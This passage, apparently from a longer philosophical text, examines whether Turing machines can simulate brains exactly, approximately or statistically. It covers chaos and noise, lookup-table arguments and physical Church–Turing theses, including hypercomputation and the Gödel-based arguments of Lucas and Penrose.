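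| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

If the analyser's answers have exactly these probabilities, the chance that both machines type the same answer on a given occasion is 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.55² + 0.19² + 0.06², or about 0.37. So they usually disagree, but an interrogator with one answer from each cannot tell which machine gave which.

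A longer series of answers could distinguish the computer from the analyser. If a worn gear makes the analyser read slightly high all day, it may type 3.15 ten times in a row. A computer that chose each answer independently would do that about once in 16 million series of ten. To avoid being detected this way, the computer has to match the probabilities of whole series of answers.

The computer's choices do not have to be truly random. Turing pointed out that a machine whose choices depend on the digits of π would normally look the same to an observer as one with a random element. An observer could therefore often mistake an ordinary, deterministic Turing machine for one with a random element.

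### Exact and approximate simulation

Turing had a stronger argument for discrete-state machines, because a universal machine can simulate any such machine exactly by working through its table. The argument doesn't extend to the nervous system, which in Turing's view has no such table, so he needed the example of the analyser.

People use the word "simulate" both for approximating a system's behavior and for reproducing it exactly. The physicist Richard Feynman separated the two in a passage that Wolman (2015) quotes in *Simulation Quantization*. He said that numerical algorithms for the equations of physics can give an approximate view of what ought to happen, but he wanted to discuss a computer that would do "exactly the same as nature".

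Another physicist, David Deutsch, proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system that someone could build from finite means. Wolman takes "perfectly" to mean that the computer's inputs and outputs match the system's, whatever happens in between. He also reports Piccinini's complaint that Deutsch's principle is ambiguous. It may mean that everything in the universe is a digital computing system, which a universal computer can reproduce as it would any other computer, or only that we can approximate any physical process as accurately as we like.

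This ambiguity makes a bad argument look good. People argue that because a universal machine can simulate every Turing machine, it can simulate anything, including a brain. But the theorem they start from is about exact simulation and covers only systems with a machine table. Using it to conclude that a brain can be simulated exactly assumes that the brain has such a table, and the theorem does not support the conclusion that a brain can be simulated approximately. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, notes that some writers state versions of the Church–Turing thesis on which every physical system can be "simulated", when they appear to mean "approximated". Others infer from a successful computer model of the brain that the brain computes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, scientists also model rivers and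 planetary systems on computers.

### What has to match

A claim that a computer approximately simulates a system is incomplete unless it specifies which quantities the computer must match, how closely, and for how long. It must also specify whether the computer has to reproduce what the system does on a particular occasion or only the probabilities of its possible behaviors.

Suppose the computer has to follow a single history. Let q(t) be the quantity we care about and q\*(t) the computer's value for it. The simulation is good to within an error ε for a time T if

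|q\*(t) − q(t)| ≤ ε for every t from 0 to T.

If only the statistics matter, let P(A) be the probability that the system's history up to time T is of kind A, and P\*(A) the probability that the computer's output is. The requirement is then

|P\*(A) − P(A)| ≤ ε for every kind of history A.

Suppose an interrogator reads one transcript, which is equally likely to come from the person or the machine. Under the statistical requirement, no method of judging can identify the source correctly more than (1 + ε)/2 of the time. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

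Turing's prediction specified the quantities, the time and the permitted error. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of typed questions and answers. The machine would not have to type what a particular person would have typed that day.

Scientists usually simulate a system approximately by using the equations that describe it to calculate its successive states in small steps. The body falling through air in the previous section obeys dv/dt = g − kv, with g = 9.8 and k = 0.1. A computer can start from v = 0 and repeatedly replace v with v + (g − kv)h, where h is the length of a step in seconds. With steps of one second, the computed speed after ten seconds is 63.8 metres per second, while the true speed is 61.9. With steps of a tenth of a second, the computed speed is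 62.1, and still shorter steps bring it as close to the true speed as we like.

Falling through air is an easy case because errors in the starting speed shrink over time. If we get the starting speed wrong by 1 metre per second, the predicted speed ten seconds later is wrong by only 0.37 metres per second.

### A table of every conversation

If only the typed characters matter and the conversation has a fixed maximum length, some machine can always simulate a person's side of it. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible exchanges of 1,000 characters. A table could have a row for each exchange, specifying what a certain person would type at each point. Because the table is finite, it could be built into a Turing machine's instructions. The machine would not need its tape, since a finite automaton with one state for each possible partial conversation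 could do the same.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) makes this argument with a far more generous limit. He observes that people judge one another to be conscious after perhaps a few seconds. Even if conversations can run to 10²⁰ bits, a finite table still covers all of them. He concludes that if there is a fundamental obstacle to a computer's passing the Turing test, "it is not to be found in computability theory".

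The same reasoning applies to every function with finitely many possible inputs. Turing's unsolvable problem about printing a 0 is an example if we consider only machines whose descriptions have at most 1,000 letters. The list of correct answers is then finite, and some Turing machine contains it, but we have no general method for finding out which one. So the existence of a table for a person does not show that the person computes anything, or that anyone could write the table down.

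Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that matching behaviour is not enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always responds sensibly. They might do this by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

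This machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that the person copying the moves is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

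*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. One weakness in its behaviour is that it could not discuss today's news if the programmers finished last year. Block answered that an intelligent castaway could not discuss the news either.

A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that there are about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each, and he admitted that this exceeds the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly, but it is less effective against someone who claims only that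 sensible conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence in a universe like ours.

Aaronson thinks the size of the table matters for a different reason. Computability theory covers only whether a machine exists for a given task. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory a task requires grow with its size, and each additional character multiplies the table's rows by 27. So people who believe that no computer could simulate human conversation can coherently claim that every program for it needs resources that grow exponentially with the conversation's length, and that no program can therefore do much better than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and no prospect of a proof, since mathematicians cannot even prove the much better-defined conjecture that P ≠ NP. That conjecture says that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve.

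Complexity also suggests an answer to Block. If a program fits into an ordinary computer and still converses like a person, the natural explanation for its compactness is that it contains representations of concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, which the table lacks. Aaronson finds this answer extremely interesting but is reluctant to accept the implication that a system might be conscious because the resources it needs grow slowly enough. Block had already replied that anyone who adds a condition about efficiency has conceded his point, since efficiency is a fact about the inner process. He added that human brains may only postpone an exponential explosion long enough to cope.

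People also use lookup tables. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a child who multiplies 771 by 81 by combining products she knows by heart, such as 7 × 8. If she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she would only have to look up the answer. For numbers of that size, the two methods are weakly equivalent. Šekrst and Skansi say that a program consisting of a huge table merely routes questions to answers.

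### Doubling and the horizon of prediction

Some very simple systems are almost impossible to follow for long. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part of the result. Mathematicians write this rule as x → 2x mod 1 and call it the doubling map. In binary notation, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that has crossed the point. Starting from 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, the map gives

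```
binary:    0.1011  ->  0.011  ->  0.11  ->  0.1  ->  0
decimal:   0.6875  ->  0.375  ->  0.75  ->  0.5  ->  0
```

Each step uses up one binary digit of the starting value. After 1,000 steps, the first ten binary digits of x are what used to be digits 1,001 to 1,010. To predict step 1,000 to ten binary digits, we therefore need about 1,010 binary digits of the starting value, or about 304 decimal digits. No instrument is nearly that precise. If we know the starting value to 60 binary digits, or about 18 decimal digits, we can predict step 50 to ten binary digits but know nothing about step 60.

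The doubling map is a standard example of chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ, then after a time t it is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size we can accept, ε. This happens at about

T = (1/λ) ln(ε/δ).

For the doubling map, errors double at each step, so λ = ln 2. With δ = 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, the formula correctly gives T = 1,000. Because T depends on the logarithm of δ, measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten steps. The formula is an estimate that holds while errors are small, and it sets no limit for the falling body, whose errors shrink.

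Chaos does not make a system uncomputable. If a rule gives us the starting value to as many digits as we want, a Turing machine can compute any later step as accurately as we want. The doubling map, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, takes 1/3 to 2/3, back to 1/3, and so on forever. But a computer that stores only the first 54 binary digits of 1/3 reaches 0 after 54 steps and stays there, even though it carries out each step exactly. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, use the doubling map to show that this happens with every finite string of binary digits.

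### Getting only the statistics right

The statistics of the doubling map are much easier to reproduce than any one of its histories. For almost every starting value, the map spends equal time in intervals of equal length, and its successive digits behave like tosses of a fair coin. A machine could reproduce these statistics by storing just ten binary digits. At each step it would delete the first digit, move the others one place to the left, and toss a coin to fill the last place.

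This machine's readings have exactly the same probabilities as ten-digit readings from a doubling map with a random starting value, however long both run. The machine needs only 1,024 states and a coin, while predicting a single reading of the map at step 1,000 takes 1,010 digits of the starting value. But if we start the machine with the first ten digits of a particular x, then after ten steps its readings are unrelated to those the map produces from x.

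Researchers who simulate the atmosphere or large collections of molecules commonly settle for statistics too. Instead of predicting one course of events over long times, they average over many simulated ones. Ah-Weng and Coveney found that even these averages can go wrong. They studied another chaotic rule, x → 4x(1 − x), using a standard format with 1,065,353,217 numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding merges histories that should separate, and after 100 steps the computer could reach fewer than a million of those numbers. Running a simulation for longer can therefore make its averages worse. Rounding up or down at random delayed the problem in some cases but left large errors in others. *When Chaos Meets Computers* reports that digital computers fail to show the true long-run behaviour of the doubling map even with high-precision arithmetic. The coin machine avoids the problem because each toss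 supplies a new digit.

### Noise in the brain

Turing's remark about nervous impulses suggests that brains also amplify small differences, at least sometimes. If so, no simulation could follow the fine detail of a particular brain for very long. But brains are also noisy, which limits how closely we can reasonably expect a simulation to match one.

When random disturbances of size σ keep affecting a chaotic system, we can predict it only for a time of about (1/λ) ln(ε/σ), even if we know its starting state perfectly. The first disturbance grows just as a measurement error would. Suppose, for illustration, that differences in a brain's activity double every 50 milliseconds and that the noise is a thousandth of the size of the signals. The noise would then grow as large as the signals in ten doublings, or half a second. If we could return the brain to the same starting state and run it again,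 its activity would soon differ from the first run. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject a simulation for differing from the brain as much as a second run would.

This makes exact tracking pointless only for the quantities that the noise affects. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 will almost certainly still say so tomorrow, whatever happens to individual impulses, and a good simulation would give the same answer. The same person's choice between two equally tempting desserts may well depend on noise, in which case the simulation should choose each about half the time.

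Block relied on a related idea to extend his table from typed sentences to everything a person sees, hears and does. He argued that one could round off every stimulus to the senses without affecting behaviour, provided the rounding was fine enough, since no physical system is an infinitely powerful amplifier. The doubling map shows that the precision required depends on how long the system runs. Over 1,000 steps it amplifies differences by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is finite but would require absurdly fine rounding. Coarser rounding may be harmless in a noisy system, because rounding errors much smaller than the noise may change what the system does on a given occasion while hardly changing the probabilities.

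Noise also limits a continuous system's memory. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) measures this memory by the most information the system can carry from one moment to the next. If a quantity varies between 0 and 1 with noise of about a thousandth, only about 1,000 of its values are reliably distinguishable, so it can carry about ten bits. In this respect a noisy continuous system resembles a probabilistic finite automaton, although the system's states have no sharp boundaries.

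Noise can make a system's long-run statistics easier to compute. Braverman and colleagues cite systems that follow computable rules but have long-run statistics that no Turing machine can compute. These examples depend on extremely fine structure, which even a little noise destroys. They prove that if a system stays within suitable bounds and is subject to small random noise of a specified kind, a Turing machine can compute its long-run statistics to any accuracy. The theorem concerns mathematical models, and its proof uses an exhaustive search, so it doesn't provide a practical way to simulate a brain. But it does show that continuity and chance together don't rule out simulation.

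### Piccinini's dilemma

Piccinini doubts that computers can approximate everything in any interesting sense. If an approximation can be as far from the original as we like, the claim is trivially true. A program that always prints "15 degrees" would count as approximating the temperature of any oven, even with an error of a few hundred degrees. Under stricter standards the claim is no longer trivial, but Piccinini thinks it is far from true. If a system's behaviour involves chance, a computation can show what the system might do but not what it will do. If the system is chaotic, the computation soon diverges from what we observe. He adds that if any physical process is not Turing-computable, current methods cannot, in a strict sense, approximate it at all.

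Piccinini's points about chance and chaos assume that the computer has to follow a single history. If only the statistics have to match, Turing's digital computer can imitate a differential analyser that involves chance, and the coin machine can imitate the chaotic doubling map without error. Matching the statistics is still a demanding standard. A computer that always answered 3.14 when asked for π would be more accurate than the analyser, but it would fail as a simulation of it, because the analyser gives some other answer 45 percent of the time. This standard lies between the two that Piccinini rejects, and simulations of some chaotic and chancy systems can meet it. He could accept it, since he says that the right standard depends on what investigators want from a model.

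Even the statistical standard is hard to apply to a mind, however. The simulation has to give the right probability to each thing the person might say, given everything that has happened to them so far. Matching how often people say various things isn't enough, since a machine that typed common English remarks in the right proportions would be hopeless at conversation. We can ask an analyser for the value of π a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer, but a person asked the same question a thousand times remembers the earlier occasions, so we never observe the same case twice. We would have to estimate most of the probabilities from other people, similar situations, or a theory of how the brain works. So we could hardly establish that a simulation of a whole person was accurate just by comparing its outputs with the person's.

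Behaviour alone cannot identify a machine, so even a perfect statistical match would leave open which machine the mind is. If the match is only approximate, the machine that is good enough may also change with the permitted error and the length of time. The table for 1,000 characters does not cover 1,001, and calculating a fall in steps of a hundredth of a second takes a different program from calculating it in steps of a tenth. If several different machines approximate a mind, the mind cannot be identical with all of them.

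## Whether physics already guarantees that a brain can be simulated

Some people think we can know that a Turing machine could simulate a brain without studying brains at all. They argue as follows:

1. A brain is a physical system.
2. A Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system does.
3. So a Turing machine can compute whatever a brain does.
4. So the mind is a Turing machine.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because many different machines could match the same brain. Step 3 would still matter, though, because it would settle whether a brain can be simulated at all. Step 3 depends on premise 2, which people often defend by citing the Church–Turing thesis.

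### The Church–Turing fallacy

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by following instructions with pencil and paper. Copeland uses the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from this thesis that if the mind is a mechanism, it computes, or at least a Turing machine could simulate it.

Piccinini finds what may be the earliest example in a 1951 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. McCulloch and Pitts had shown how to design nets of idealised neurons to a given specification. Von Neumann took their result to prove that a suitable net can realise anything someone can "completely and unambiguously put into words".

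We can easily describe in words a function that no Turing machine can compute. Number all the Turing machines, and let h(n) be 1 if the nth machine eventually halts when it starts with the number n on its tape, and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose some machine computed h. We could then build a machine D that starts with a number n, works out h(n), halts if the answer is 0 and runs forever if it is 1. D is also a Turing machine, so it has a number, d. If D starts with d on its tape, it halts if and only if h(d) = 0. But h(d) = 0 means that D runs forever when it starts with d, so D would halt if and only if it did not halt. That is impossible, so no Turing machine computes h.

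The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a computer with enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". But h follows a rule, and no ordinary computer can compute it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis also quotes a more cautious passage they wrote in 1983, in which they assume "with some safety" that what the brain does is computable. That assumption makes the argument valid, but it is also what the argument was supposed to establish.

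Searle, who opposes computationalism, made the same mistake. In 1992 he wrote that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer could simulate the brain. He took the thesis to cover anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. But the thesis covers such a process only if a clerk could do each step with pencil and paper, and someone still has to show that the brain works in such steps. Jon Doyle, for example, suggested counting a group of molecules' settling into equilibrium as one basic operation. The thesis does not cover operations like this, which could conceivably produce functions that no Turing machine computes.

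In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes finding the fallacy in an encyclopedia entry published under his name. He had written that computers can reproduce mental processes if McCulloch and Pitts were right that mental processes are computational. The "if" clause disappeared during editing, so the published sentence derived the conclusion from Turing's thesis alone.

The philosopher Judson Webb tried to extend Turing's argument about the clerk to everything a person does. Turing had limited the clerk to finitely many states of mind because the clerk would otherwise confuse some of them. But that reason applies only to states that matter in a calculation. A person catching a ball does not have to tell every internal state apart from every other, and neuroscientists routinely describe neurons with continuous quantities.

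Dennett offered a better argument. A theory that explains intelligence must not assume intelligent parts, or it leaves some intelligence unexplained. So the smallest parts in the theory must do only what "any fool can do", and a Turing machine can do all of that. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures, but points out that a mechanism's parts need not follow procedures. A heart valve, for example, is unintelligent and follows no procedure, so we can't infer from its lack of intelligence whether a Turing machine could calculate how it moves.

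### A modest thesis and a bold one

Premise 2 is a claim about physics, so it needs evidence from physics. Piccinini distinguishes two claims that are both called the "physical Church–Turing thesis". The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system computes. The bold thesis extends this to everything a physical system does, even if the system is not computing.

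The modest thesis applies only to processes that someone could use to find the values of a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computation in physical systems, a user must be able to set the input, read the output without error and repeat the run. There must also be a rule connecting inputs to outputs that one can state without mentioning the process. The thesis would be false if someone could build a reliable hypercomputer, a device that computes a function no Turing machine can, such as h. Every computing device built so far fits the thesis.

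But the modest thesis applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing system, which the thesis does not settle. If the brain is one, the thesis implies that it doesn't compute h. To reach a conclusion about brains merely from the fact that they are physical, one needs the bold thesis.

### What Gandy proved

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, proved a theorem about machines whose parts may all change at once, unlike a clerk, who alters one symbol at a time. As Copeland and Shagrir (2007) summarise it in *Physical computation*, the theorem is that any machine that satisfies four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine.

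Two of the principles require a machine's states to be described as finite structures of parts within parts, with a fixed limit on the levels of nesting. Another requires the machine to be made from a limited number of types of basic part. The most important is the principle of local causation, which says that each change in the machine depends only on what is near the parts that change. These principles rest on the physical assumptions that the parts cannot be smaller than a certain size and that no signal can travel faster than a certain speed.

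The Game of Life shows why such a machine cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't. All the cells on the grid change together, but each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Those nine cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. A Turing machine can store the outcome for each pattern, then look up and record the next state of each cell in turn before starting the next tick. This is slower than updating all the cells at once, but the result is exact.

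The argument fails without the two physical assumptions. If parts could be as small as we like, a box could contain infinitely many of them. If signals could be as fast as we like, one part could respond to infinitely many others at once. Newtonian physics sets no minimum size for parts and no maximum speed for signals. The mathematician Brian Davies described a Newtonian machine that does some work and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which does the same. The series of machines completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Davies added that this is impossible in our universe because matter consists of atoms.

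Gandy's theorem is mathematics, and no one seriously disputes it. His belief that every deterministic machine that works in discrete steps satisfies his principles is much less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church–Turing thesis mentions exceptions, including some processes whose parts are not synchronized. Gandy excluded continuous systems. Turing was certain that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, so Gandy's theorem applies to a brain only if Turing was wrong or the differences he had in mind do not matter to thinking.

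### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch's principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system built from finite means, including continuous systems. Deutsch (1985) pointed out in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that the universal Turing machine cannot do this in classical physics, because its states are discrete while classical systems are continuous. His principle therefore does not support the claim that a Turing machine could perfectly simulate a brain.

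Deutsch stated without proof that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate every finite, realisable physical system. The basic unit of such a computer, the qubit, can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits together generally takes 2ⁿ weights. A Turing machine can calculate these weights as accurately as we like, so the quantum computer doesn't compute any function that a Turing machine cannot. But the calculation may be impractically long. For 300 qubits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ weights, more than the number of particles in the visible universe. If thinking depended on quantum states of this size, a Turing machine could still simulate it in principle, but no ordinary computer could do so by listing the weights.

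Deutsch also held that his principle underlies the Church–Turing thesis. Timpson (2004) argues in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* that it does not. Timpson seems right about the thesis in its original sense, since Turing based his argument for it on what a clerk can see and remember rather than on the laws of physics.

Turing machines cannot write down most of the values that a continuous quantity can take, because there are uncountably many values and only countably many Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore discusses a weaker claim, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The claim is interesting only if one program works for the system in general. Given a sufficiently exact description of the starting state, a time and a permitted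 error, that program must calculate the state at that time to within the error. If we could choose a new program for each result, the claim would be too easy to satisfy, because any finite list of digits is the output of some program.

According to the encyclopedia, it is an open question whether the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is true. This weaker version of the bold thesis is the one that matters for simulating brains, and people have proposed several kinds of physical process as possible counterexamples.

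### Chance

Suppose a detector next to a radioactive sample prints 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does, and that the two digits are always equally likely. The chance that its first 100 digits match those printed by a particular Turing machine is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If the detector runs forever, the chance that all its digits match is zero. Because there are only countably many Turing machines, the chance that any of them prints the same digits as the detector is also zero.

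If such chance exists, no Turing machine can reproduce everything that physical systems do. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics deny that it exists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as plausible enough to take seriously. The encyclopedia also argues that the detector does not threaten the modest thesis. No rule determines which digits are correct, and nobody could repeat the run to check them, so the detector does not compute a function.

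Even if some events in a brain happen by chance, a Turing machine with a source of random bits could match the brain's statistics, provided those events have computable probabilities.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a problem that does not involve chance. They studied the equation for waves such as sound in three dimensions and proved that a wave can start in a form that a Turing machine can compute to any accuracy and later take a form that no Turing machine can compute.

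We can construct an example with a spherical wave. Let f(r) be its height at distance r from the centre at time 0, when the wave is momentarily at rest. If waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the height at the centre at time 1 is

f(1) + f′(1),

where f′(1) is the slope of f at distance 1. So a ripple that is far too low to notice can still have a large effect at the centre if it is steep enough.

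Now use the function h, which tells us which Turing machines halt. For each machine n that halts, add the following ripple to f in a shell around distance 1:

4⁻ⁿ · 2⁻ˢ · sin(2ˢ(r − 1)),

where s is the number of steps the machine takes before it halts. At distance 1, each ripple has a height of 0 and a slope of 4⁻ⁿ.

We can compute the starting wave as accurately as we like. To find f to within 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, we run the first 50 machines for 100 steps each and ignore all other ripples, whose combined height is too small to matter. But the height at the centre at time 1 is the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over every n for which machine n halts. In base 4, the nth digit of this number is 1 if machine n halts and 0 if it doesn't. A Turing machine that could compute the height to any accuracy could therefore compute h, which no Turing machine can do.

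The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether starting conditions like those of Pour-El and Richards are physically possible. Sound cannot have the starting conditions in this example. If the unit of distance is a metre, the ripple for a machine that halts after 100 steps has a wavelength of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ metres, which is far smaller than an air molecule.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong gave a more general answer in 2002 by proving that a Turing machine can compute the later heights of a wave if the description of the starting wave lets the machine approximate its slopes as well as its heights. In the example, no machine can compute the starting slope at distance 1, so the uncomputable number was already present in the starting wave and only changed from a slope into a height. Weihrauch and Zhong concluded that the result of Pour-El and Richards probably doesn't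 help anyone design a wave computer that can compute things a Turing machine can't.

Their answer is convincing for waves, but it doesn't establish the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis for other physical systems. It also shows that "computable" has no single meaning for continuous systems. Whether a Turing machine can simulate such a system may depend on which features of its starting state we count as given.

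### Networks with exact weights

Some neural networks would be hypercomputers if we could build them. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks whose weights (connection strengths) can be any real numbers. A single weight can encode every value of h as the binary number 0.h(1)h(2)h(3)… The network can bring the digits forward one at a time, as the doubling map does, until it reaches the required one. Given enough time, such networks can compute any function from strings of 0s and 1s to 0 or 1.

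The thousandth binary digit changes the weight by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and no known physical quantity is anywhere near that exact. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, for a broad class of analogue noise, even an arbitrarily small amount reduces the computational power of such networks to that of finite automata.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that these networks need weights that no Turing machine can compute, so building one would already require the ability to hypercompute. Even if nature supplied such a weight without anyone calculating it, we would have no way to tell that it contained h rather than some other series of digits. The result about noise applies wherever the weight comes from, and neurons are noisy, so brains are very unlikely to outdo Turing machines in this way.

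### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Another way to compute h would be to finish an infinite calculation. Suppose a Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find h(n), it would write 0 on a special square and then simulate machine n, replacing the 0 with a 1 if machine n halts. After two seconds, the square would contain the right answer whether or not machine n halts.

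No known machine can speed up like this, but Einstein's general theory of relativity may offer a substitute. In some of the spacetimes it allows, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, two routes start from the same place. One goes on forever, while the other takes a finite time to reach a point from which the whole of the first is in the past. A computer could take the endless route and send a signal if machine n ever halted. A traveller on the other route would find out in a finite time whether it had. Such regions may exist around huge rotating black holes, and the mathematician István Németi and his colleagues have suggested that people might one day build a computer that uses one.

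The practical objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are serious. We probably can't reach the nearest suitable black hole. An endless calculation may need unlimited memory and therefore unlimited matter, and a machine that runs forever will break down with probability 1. Németi's group has considered using many machines that copy and correct one another, but these would need even more matter.

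Even if someone overcame these difficulties, there is little reason to believe, as Piccinini remarks, that anything in the nervous system has access to such resources. A black-hole computer would therefore refute the modest thesis for machines in general without casting much doubt on whether we can simulate a brain.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from mathematics that human minds can do what no Turing machine can, rather than looking for uncomputable physics and asking whether brains use it.

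They relied on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for which a machine can check every proof. Suppose a system F includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly if F doesn't prove it. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F could also prove G's negation, which would make F inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true.

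Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed his own versions in 1989 and 1994. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine can produce exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician could ever prove. These are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F does not prove its sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
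4. So the mathematician can prove something that the machine cannot produce, which contradicts the supposition.

The main objection, which Putnam made as early as 1960, is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and the argument doesn't explain how they could know this. A system that captured everything a human could prove might be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Experts make mistakes about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on the axioms he published in 1893, and Bertrand Russell later showed that they were inconsistent.

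Penrose replied that mathematicians have good reason to trust the methods they consider beyond doubt. Even if they do, a mathematician may trust her own methods without knowing that F describes them. She might be equivalent to a machine without being able to find out which one. At most, the argument shows that if she is a consistent machine, she can't prove by her own methods both which machine she is and that it is consistent. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve.

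Lucas could accept that a computer might prove any number of famous conjectures, because his argument needs only one sentence that a given machine can't prove. We can always build another machine that proves that sentence, by adding it as an axiom, but there will then be another sentence that the new machine can't prove. So how well computers do mathematics doesn't settle whether Lucas is right.

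If the argument from Gödel's theorem worked, the brain would do something no Turing machine could, so it would have to obey physical laws that no Turing machine could simulate. Penrose accepted this and proposed that the brain uses an uncomputable process in which quantum states collapse. But there is no independent evidence that any such process is uncomputable, so his proposal depends heavily on that argument.

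### Undecidable questions about physics

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply Gödel's theorem to the universe as a whole in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a computational theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, some true sentences in its language have no proof in it. They infer that no purely algorithmic theory could account for all of physical reality, and that the universe cannot be a simulation, because a simulation would be algorithmic.

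In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short independent paper, Redden (2025) replies that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. No general method can determine whether a given pattern in the Game of Life will ever settle down, but anyone can work out each tick by applying the rule to the one before. A simulation only has to get from each state to the next, and it can do that without proving every truth about where the process will end up.

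The reply succeeds against the inference from Gödel's theorem. To show that no Turing machine could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need to identify a physical process whose next state, or whose probabilities for the next state, no Turing machine could calculate. They write that Gödel's unprovable sentences correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes, but they don't derive any such fact from a physical theory. They also rely on the Lucas–Penrose argument without answering Putnam's objection. Redden also wrongly cites the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what a human clerk can calculate, as the reason nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible.

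Some questions in physics are undecidable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. They constructed model materials that have a gap or not depending on whether a certain Turing machine halts. The models are artificial, as Cubitt admits, and the theorem is about infinitely large pieces of material. For any finite piece, a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels as accurately as we like.

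The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis from the stronger "Total thesis", the claim that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of every system's behaviour. The Total thesis fails for an idealised universal Turing machine with an endless tape, because no Turing machine can calculate, for every input, whether that machine will halt. But a second universal machine can still simulate the first perfectly. Similarly, we might be able to simulate a person's brain for any length of time without having a general way to answer questions such as whether that person, if immortal, would ever change their mind about something.

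### If the universe is a computer

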